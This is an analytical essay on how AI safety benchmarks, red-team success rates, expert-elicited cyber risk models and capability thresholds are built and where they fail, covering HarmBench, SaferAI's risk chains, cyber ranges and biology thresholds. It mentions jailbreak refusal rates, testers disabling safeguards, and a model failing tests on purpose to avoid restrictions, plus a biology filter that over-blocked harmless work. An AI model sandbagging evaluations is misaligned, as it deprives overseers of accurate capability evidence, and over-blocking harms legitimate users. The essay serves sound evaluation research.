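A success rate can be accurate and still average over largely unrelated behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether HarmBench has this problem. It used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard maintained by Stanford researchers. A model passed an item only if two language-model judges both gave its response the safest possible mark. Three other sets of harmful requests on the leaderboard were of no use because almost every model passed almost every item, whereas the average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%.

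The researchers wanted to know whether a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain which models passed which items. It might not if models treat some kinds of requests differently from others. Suppose a benchmark has 80 dangerous requests and 20 requests for copyrighted text. One model refuses 68 of the dangerous requests and 2 of the copyright ones, and another refuses 50 and all 20. Both score 70, even though the first is better at refusing dangerous requests and much worse at refusing copyright ones.

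Their first test used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how much of the trait the model has, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is how sharply the item separates models with more of the trait from models with less. The researchers fitted several versions of this formula to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They compared versions with a single trait to one with three separate traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

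Log-loss, which penalizes predictions for giving a low probability to what actually happened, was 0.322 for the best single-trait version and 0.258 for the three-trait version. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from roughly 72% to 77%. The three-trait version also did better on all five random divisions of the data.

Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. When the researchers removed the copyright items, treating direct and contextual requests as separate traits still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The two traits had a correlation of 0.785 in the full data. This is weak evidence that they are distinct, and Stewart and colleagues do not claim to have shown that they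 are.

In the second test, the researchers looked for items that favour one developer's models. If a single trait explains the results, two models with the same amount of it should have the same chance of passing any item, whoever built them. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models after matching them on the trait. They also simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer differences to see how large a gap between developers chance could produce. Thirteen items showed a larger gap. When they instead matched the models separately on each of the three traits, only one item did.

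One would expect that if the single score mixes different traits. The two models that score 70 in the example would look evenly matched but differ on almost every kind of item. But the separate matching could also hide real differences between the developers, because it uses the same items to match the models and to compare them. The sample is also small, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other.

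The audit is good evidence against reading a HarmBench score as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but not against reading it as an estimate of α, because an average over a stated mix of requests is well defined however many traits affect it. The mix itself is hard to justify. About half of HarmBench's items are direct requests and a quarter are about copyright, and nobody has shown that real attackers divide their efforts this way. The choice of mix matters for the same reason as the weights in the rav. If the benchmark in the example had 10 copyright requests and 90 dangerous ones, and the models passed each kind at the same rates as before, their tied scores of 70 would become about 78 and 66.

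### Whether graders agree

A judge that gives different verdicts from another judge on the same response cannot be right every time both are. Researchers therefore measure agreement between raters, and they need to allow for chance when they do. Suppose two raters each call 95% of responses harmless, without reading them. They will agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

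κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In Wan and colleagues' study, κ between the judges and the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Of these, 26 report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban also concludes that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable measure, report it incompletely or leave it out. This second figure is much less certain. Three language models classified the same papers, and the four estimates, including Caban's, ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Agreement among the four raters on this question was below the minimum that Caban recommends.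 Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole field.

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, so agreement alone does not make a score valid. Many agent benchmarks use a fixed rule instead of a judge, such as checking whether the answer contains a certain word. If the question is about the capital of France and the rule checks for "Paris", the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" will pass every time. Agents that did nothing passed the airline tasks in one popular benchmark 38% of the time.

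Caban proposes calculating an upper limit on an evaluation's validity by multiplying the validity values of its tasks, simulated users and grading. With values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the limit would be 0.42. Caban concedes that this is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and could not calculate it for any of the five benchmark configurations examined because none had a usable figure for grading. Still, the multiplication shows how moderate faults at several stages could combine into a serious one.

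### What the view concedes

Chouldechova and colleagues do not think every red team should try to produce a valid rate. They agree with the sceptics that a single successful attack can serve as an "existence proof" of a failure, which requires no distribution of goals. Unlike the sceptics, they think testers can also measure how often a defined kind of attack succeeds.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes its diagnosis as qualitative because it does not quantify how much evidence is missing. That description is fair, since testers can use the two requirements to decide what to check, but not to work out how many requests they need or how strongly a result should change anyone's mind.

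The goal distribution *D* is a harder problem for the view. Testers can choose any *D* and estimate α for it accurately, but few know what real attackers ask for, and attackers change their methods when a defence stops them. A narrowly defined rate may therefore be a valid measurement of something that never happens outside the test. Specifying the conditions more carefully makes it easier to see which attackers the testers have left out.

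Even with a valid success rate for realistic attackers, an analyst would need the number of attempts and the harm from each success to estimate risk, as in the copyright calculation.

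## The view that scores become risk estimates inside a risk model

The damage criminals could do with a model that solves 55% of Cybench depends partly on how many of them would use it, how often they would attack, how well their victims defend themselves and how much the victims stand to lose, so the score alone is not enough to estimate it. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wants analysts to quantify each of these factors and combine them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes model capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk".

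SaferAI cannot fit a link function to outcomes because there are so few recorded harms from AI. Instead, it asks experts what the scores mean, and most doubts about its method come from this use of expert judgment in place of outcome data.

### Building the chain

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. The classifications they borrow from government and industry give 560 combinations. They keep a few that are realistic, have mostly been common in the past and would probably change if attackers used AI. They exclude, for example, a hobbyist breaking into a well-guarded defence target.

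They then split each scenario into four factors and multiply them:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × P(success) × damage per success

An attack has several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so the probability of success is itself a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

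The analysts next estimate the baseline, which is the value of every factor when attackers get no real help from AI. They take these values from incident reports, police and government figures, and security companies' data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. An expert then reviews them. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, the researchers planted false values for three of the twelve probabilities in one expert's copy, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that a review can catch gross errors, but an expert may still miss a wrong value that looks plausible.

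The analysts use benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. They choose a benchmark for each factor, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each of these tasks, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve that task and any easier ones, but nothing harder. They estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that model.

The table works through one chain with invented numbers. A criminal group breaks into companies, installs malware and demands a ransom.

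| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability of getting in | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Probability that the malware then works | 25% | 32% | 1.28 |
| Probability of then reaching valuable data | 40% | 45% | 1.125 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.10 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$59.4 million** | **2.97** |

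Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed, giving 40 successful attacks. With AI, they make 3,000 attempts, of which 3.6% succeed, giving 108. None of the six factors rises by more than 28%, but the expected damage almost triples. Errors compound in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each factor by 25% will produce a damage estimate 3.8 times too high.

SaferAI also divides the increase among the factors in the chain, in proportion to the logarithms of their ratios, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Here the three probabilities together account for 54% of the increase, the two measures of the number of attacks for 37%, and the damage per attack for 9%.

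Nobody knows these values exactly, so for each factor the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A computer fits a curve to each set of answers. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible totals. Each draw uses only one expert's curves because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect bigger losses.

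This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, but not how much damage varies from year to year. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain attack happens about once a decade and costs $1 billion. The simulation would give an average of $100 million a year with no uncertainty, although most years would see no damage and a few would see $1 billion. Murray and colleagues want the method to support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages. To support such claims about actual rather than average damages, an analyst would also have to simulate the random variation from year to year.

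Red-team scores could also be used in the chain. The experts assume that attackers have full use of the model, and SaferAI leaves out the chance that safeguards stop them, because people keep finding ways around safeguards. An attack success rate, defined as carefully as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, could help to estimate that chance. If safeguards kept the model from 40% of the groups in the table, the average chance that the malware works would fall from 32% to 29.2%.

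### The first trial

SaferAI tried out the step from benchmark score to probability in a pilot study published in March 2025. In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware and steals data or money. The study covered only the probability that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another project had put this at 25% without AI.

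Cybench suited the purpose because it records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. The researchers picked five exercises whose fastest times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. At a two-hour online workshop, the experts spent 15 minutes on each one. They read a description, wrote down an estimate, discussed it in their group for five minutes, and revised it.

The researchers invited twenty people, and eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left halfway through. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the figures for the harder exercises come from five people.

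The experts raised their estimate of the probability of success from 25% to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that solves all of Cybench. If nothing else in the chain changed, expected damage would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline for the models of the time and 1.6 to 2.6 times for the model that solves all of Cybench. The range for that model involves some extrapolation, since four Cybench exercises took human teams longer than the hardest one the experts saw.

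The published probabilities correspond only loosely to the scale. The five experts who stayed to the end gave an average final estimate of 36.0% for an exercise that took the fastest team 42 minutes and 35.4% for one that took about two hours. One expert gave the longer exercise a lower estimate because it seemed more tedious and less creative. Another changed an estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

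Much of the width of the top range comes from a disagreement between the two discussion groups, which had the same information about what the model could do. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B gave lower estimates, reasoning that the exercises are neat, isolated puzzles while real malware development is messy, so solving them is weak evidence that a model can do that work.

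The members of each group had persuaded one another to adopt a shared line of reasoning, so their answers are closer to two opinions than to five. More experts would help only if they reasoned separately. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time simply because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

In December 2025 SaferAI applied the method to complete attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable state hackers stealing secrets. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions by 14 kinds of objective. Each factor they expected AI to change depended on scores from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40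 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, although several of the attacks begin with deception. For those steps, the experts had to use the model's hacking ability to guess how persuasive it would be.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, in which a ransomware gang attacks a small business. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for every one, then discuss them at a workshop and submit a second set. SaferAI's later post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

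The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The gap widened as the imagined model became more capable. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its success rate, but one expert can expect ten times as many attackers where another expects no change.

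A few extreme answers can therefore determine the result. Suppose, in an invented example, that nine experts' answers imply yearly damages of $20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 and 1,000 million. The average is $143 million, more than twice the highest of the other eight estimates. The human estimates in the study were skewed in the same way, and the average increase in risk lay above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results.

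Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as perhaps they should if they know they are outliers. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

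For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If all three quantities in the chain were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower even with identical probabilities. The researchers found that the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger.

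The results suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But the researchers also found a less interesting cause, which lies in how the method calculates averages. For quantities it uses the formula

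mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage has a most likely value of $1 million and bounds of $0.5 million and $19.5 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the bounds to $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million, and AI appears to have cut the damage by three-quarters. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges like this.

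Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using comparisons instead, for instance to decide which risks to deal with first. Their advice about the exact numbers is sound, but the comparisons need nearly as much care, because the way a language model draws its ranges may have given two of the nine scenarios the wrong sign.

### Comparing the estimates with events

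Researchers could tell that NICE Framingham overestimated cardiovascular risk because they knew what had happened to the patients. Nobody has made the equivalent check on SaferAI's estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* states that the organisation has not yet validated its models against real incidents, and calls such validation essential. Agreement among the experts, or between them and simulated experts, cannot replace it, because they could all be wrong in the same direction.

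Cybercrime is a promising place to start testing risk models because it happens so often. In the invented chain above, the model predicts 108 successful attacks a year with AI and 40 without, a difference far too large to explain by chance. Murray and colleagues likewise say of their own method that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, something in the model needs fixing.

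The counts are hard to get. Victims often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation, and attackers do not publish their failures, so even the baseline probabilities rest on little data. Better records are starting to appear. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sort real attacks in which criminals used AI into the same MITRE categories that SaferAI uses. Such records can show which steps attackers use AI for, but checking a step's probability of success would also require knowing how many times attackers tried it and failed. Guru and colleagues also question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose, which matters because SaferAI grades its attackers by capability.

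Even with perfect records, a wrong forecast could be hard to interpret. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed while attackers improve. If companies respond to AI by patching faster, losses might stay level even though the experts were right about how much AI helps attackers. The forecast would then be wrong because of the assumption about defences, and the model would need to change.

Risk estimates for rare catastrophes are almost impossible to check. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar chain with six factors to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The baseline was 0.15% a year. The estimate rose to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, assuming that AI lets another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps to plan an attack. Ten years without such an epidemic would hardly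 help anyone choose between the two estimates, because the chance of that happening is 90% if the true figure is 1.0% and 98.5% if it is 0.15%.

Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their typical estimate for the scenario with AI was 0.6%, close to Righetti's, but seeing Righetti's estimate may have influenced theirs.

Righetti also cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That period ended long ago, but the forecast is a poor test of calibration because a single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

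Larger surveys give us more forecasts to check. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of these risks, if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance that none of these catastrophes would happen in the five years would be 15%. Reaching 2031 without one would therefore be evidence against the experts' estimates, but not decisive evidence. The experts were also judging whole outcomes, so even accurate forecasts would not show that anyone can turn a benchmark score into a probability.

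### When models reach the top of the scale

The pilot mapped Cybench scores to probabilities, and about a year later a model reached the maximum score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises tested, on every attempt. The newsletter kenhuangus quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the benchmark is "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models.

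Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, also scored 100%, so the mapping gives both models the same 40% to 65% chance of helping a criminal group succeed with its malware. But Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym, a harder test that involves reproducing flaws in real software. The mapping cannot reflect that difference, which may or may not matter for crime.

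SaferAI anticipated this problem and allows only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. Cybench met that condition in 2025 but no longer does. BountyBench, the December study's other benchmark, had more room at the time, when the best system solved 12.5% of its tasks. But whenever the best models get close to the maximum on a benchmark, someone has to choose a new one and ask the experts again. Each scenario takes eight weeks, so the models may improve about as fast as the experts can answer.

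Saturation has made the estimate easier to check. The March 2025 estimate of 40% to 65% was about a hypothetical model, but such models now exist, so researchers could look for evidence of how often criminals who use them succeed in deploying malware and compare it with the range.

### What explicit numbers are good for

SaferAI's main answer to these doubts is that even unchecked numbers are useful, because they show exactly where experts disagree. When two people say that AI "significantly" increases the risk of cyberattacks, one may mean by 10% and the other tenfold. Once they put numbers into the chain, they can see whether they differ about the number of attackers, the difficulty of one step or the size of the losses. Without the numbers, Groups A and B in the pilot might never have noticed that they disagreed about what hacking exercises measure. The researchers concluded that more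 exercises of the same kind would not help, but that trials comparing people working with and without AI would.

SaferAI takes nuclear safety as its precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the probabilities, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with minor events. This history supports using a risk model to look for weak points, but not trusting the probabilities it produces.

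In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, for example, the experts' estimates imply that attackers without AI find it harder to gain higher privileges on a system than to move through the victim's network. With the AI of late 2025, moving through the network becomes the harder step. A defender could act on that finding without believing any of the dollar figures, though it rests on the same nine people's judgement.

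Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) try the same approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, with phishing as a case study. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. SaferAI also stores its chains as Bayesian networks.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic named Fabien argues that the chain may do more harm than good. If the aim is to predict yearly damage, analysts could describe the model to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the damage directly. The experts could then account for effects the chain leaves out. For example, more criminals may attempt an attack once it proves profitable, and defenders may spend more once they start losing money. Experts might also agree on every narrow probability but disagree about the total. The chain was meant to expose disagreements, but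 it would hide this one, because the dispute would be about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose.

SaferAI's staff reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. They cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. They concede that multiplying the parts together may undo the benefit of asking narrow questions, and that the method's biggest weakness is probably that it holds the behaviour of attackers and defenders fixed.

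The size of the error depends on what the chain leaves out. Take two equally likely futures, one with 1,000 attempts of which 1% succeed and another with 3,000 of which 3% succeed. The average is 50 successful attacks. A model that treats the two factors as independent multiplies the average number of attempts, 2,000, by the average success rate, 2%, and gets 40. That error is small compared with the experts' disagreements, but it would not be if a profitable attack drew in ten times as many criminals.

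The two sides could settle much of this by asking the same experts both kinds of question about the coming year and scoring the answers when the year ends. SaferAI says it would like to use both methods and correct the detailed one against the broad one, but it has so far lacked the time and money to consult enough cybersecurity experts.

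## The view that scores need only trigger safeguards

A company may be able to decide what safeguards a model needs before release without estimating how much damage criminals would cause with it. The leading AI companies write rules in advance that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and these rules don't require anyone to state a probability of harm. If testers find that a model has one of these capabilities, or can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards.

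The highest level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a target with strengthened defences.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new one. Both definitions cover what a model can do, but leave out how many people would try to misuse it and how much harm they would do, which SaferAI wants companies to estimate.

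### When a yes-or-no answer is enough

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* dollars a year, including the cost to honest users whose requests it blocks, and prevents a fraction *r* of the expected yearly harm *H*. It is worth having if:

r × H > C

If the safeguard costs $5 million and prevents half of the harm, *H*, the company should apply it whenever *H* is above $10 million. Suppose an expert can say only that *H* lies between $50 million and $5 billion. That estimate is very rough, but the company should still apply the safeguard because the whole range is above $10 million. A better estimate could change the decision only if the plausible range included $10 million.

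A company can sometimes judge a new model by comparing it with an old one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had already judged that Claude Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against people's intentions. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic concluded that its risk was very low too. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier judgement about Fable 5 being right.

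A ranking also isn't enough to determine where the cut-off belongs. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked patients about equally well, but at the same cut-off, almost twice as many men would have qualified for treatment under one as under the other. AI companies have almost no records of outcomes to help them choose a cut-off.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

The best argument for thresholds is that a failed test can sometimes rule out a danger. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task even when given every advantage, evaluators don't need to estimate how often criminals would succeed at the hard version with its help.

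Success can rule a capability in, but this requires a different kind of test.

| | To rule the capability in | To rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The model succeeds | The model fails |
| Difficulty | No easier than the real task | No harder than the real task |
| Help and tools | No more than attackers would have | As much as any attacker could have |
| Deliberate underperformance | Cannot produce a false success | Can produce a false failure |

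Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". They turn off its refusals, give it good tools and a large budget, and let it try many times. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers their estimate to about 2%. If poor tools would make a capable model fail half the time, a failure lowers it only to about 18%. If the model fails on purpose because it has worked out that a high score would bring restrictions, the testers learn almost nothing from the failure.

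The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them in three of ten attempts in April 2026. At that success rate, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures. The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete both of the ranges then in use. The model's failure on the other range in April therefore did not rule out that a newer version would complete it soon afterwards.

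### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher.

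OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute thinks its results support the rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A test on one simulated network could not show that the models can also find unknown flaws in many real critical systems, but OpenAI's definition of Critical requires only one of the two abilities.

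The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to find out what a model can do but means the result does not apply to the public version. In judging whether the models are Critical, it matters more that parts of the test were easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several such parts. No person or AI was watching the network and responding to the intrusion. The testers had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

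The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can work their way through a carefully built network once they have some access to it, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside while defenders were looking for them. The institute plans to test starting with access and starting from outside separately in the next version of the range. For now, the result seems to support the Critical rating but not prove it.

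Failures on ranges are harder to interpret. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also examined GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular may have had a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than the institute, so the two findings need not conflict. But anyone who concluded from Irregular's result that the model couldn't take over a well-defended network would have had to revise that conclusion in December.

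### The biology threshold

Anthropic's decisions about biology have been harder because its recent models have been close to the CB-2 threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show this, because a model "below CB-2" could be useless to such attackers or help them a lot. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

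Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which 32 people used it on two research problems, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without it. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

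The low feasibility scores are the best evidence in these results that the model is below CB-2, but the exercise was not ideal for ruling the capability out. Participants had less time than a well-resourced group, which would have months to work on a weapon. They also reported significant problems with the software around the model, which were not necessarily caused by the model itself. Either limitation could have kept the scores low even if the model had the capability.

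Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have counted as crossing it. For example, if 15 working days is not enough, outsiders cannot tell whether 30 would be. He calls the company's marginal decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them are good.

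He also expects someone to eventually find a way around these models' usual failings, and doubts that this kind of test would predict such a sudden jump in capability. This worry applies to every attempt to rule a capability out, because testers can try only the tools and techniques they know about. If someone discovers a better way to use a model a month after its release, the model may cross the threshold without being changed.

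Defenders of thresholds can answer that a company can apply safeguards before a model crosses one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the widely available version of Mythos 5.1, with safeguards against biological misuse even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, and it restricted Mythos 5.1 itself to vetted users. This is a sensible precaution in case that judgment is wrong. How much protection it gives depends on how well safeguards designed with CB-1 in mind would work against the expert groups that CB-2 concerns.

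### How much the safeguards help

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer still has to find out how much the safeguards reduce the risk. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

The improvement would be much smaller against persistent attackers. If each try were independent, an attacker who made ten tries would have a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once against the old model and a 59% chance against the new one. Real tries are not independent. OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so it might well notice the attacker before the tenth try. Neither calculation gives the reduction in harm, because nobody has shown that the test requests resemble what criminals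 ask for.

Strict safeguards can also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, aiming to stop blocking such work. Virology and toxicology with possible military uses stayed off limits. If nearly all the blocks Anthropic removed were mistakes, the change made the model far more useful with almost no added risk. The definition of CB-1 doesn't help decide whether the old filter or the new one was right.

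Companies can reply that they test safeguards separately and that a threshold is only meant to ensure that they do. This is fair, but knowing the percentage by which a safeguard reduces harm is not enough to decide whether a model is safe to release. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the harm leaves $2 million of harm a year if the total would otherwise have been $20 million, and $200 million if it would have been $2 billion.

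### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can rule out a capability only while models still fail it. Cybench stopped being useful for this when models began to solve every exercise. Newer tests are becoming less useful too. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models beat it the first time it was used.

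A company that has run out of hard tests can still assume that its model has reached the higher risk level. OpenAI did so before releasing Astra, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and began preparing safeguards. This is the safe way to handle a saturated test, and it works as long as the company has stricter safeguards left to apply. It also means that a threshold stops distinguishing between models once all the new ones are above it.

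Testers can recover some of the lost information by recording more than success or failure. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy, but a typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The pass rates can't show that the newer model is clearly better at this task.

### The judgement behind the cut-off

Choosing a cut-off means judging risk, whether or not anyone writes the judgement down. Suppose a company applies the $5 million safeguard from the earlier example to models that score 60 on some benchmark but not to those that score 59. It is acting as if expected harm passes $10 million at a score of about 60. Its staff may never have thought about the harm in dollars, but if they think $10 million is far too high or too low for a model with that score, they should move the cut-off.

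The companies could reasonably defend leaving the figure out. Any number they published would rest on guesses like those of SaferAI's experts, and readers might trust it too much. The companies could also set the cut-off low on purpose, so that safeguards apply early. But neither point justifies keeping their reasoning private, since outsiders then cannot tell a deliberately low cut-off from a careless one.

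European regulators ask for somewhat more than scores that trigger safeguards. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each large-scale risk. They also agree to elicit models' capabilities well, guard against deliberate underperformance, and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments.

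But the code lets companies give their estimates in words. They can rate a risk as "moderate" or use a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", and ranges of percentages and euros are optional. Companies may also define their levels of acceptable risk by what a model can do. A developer could therefore keep its capability thresholds, add a phrase like "very low", and meet the requirement to estimate risk.

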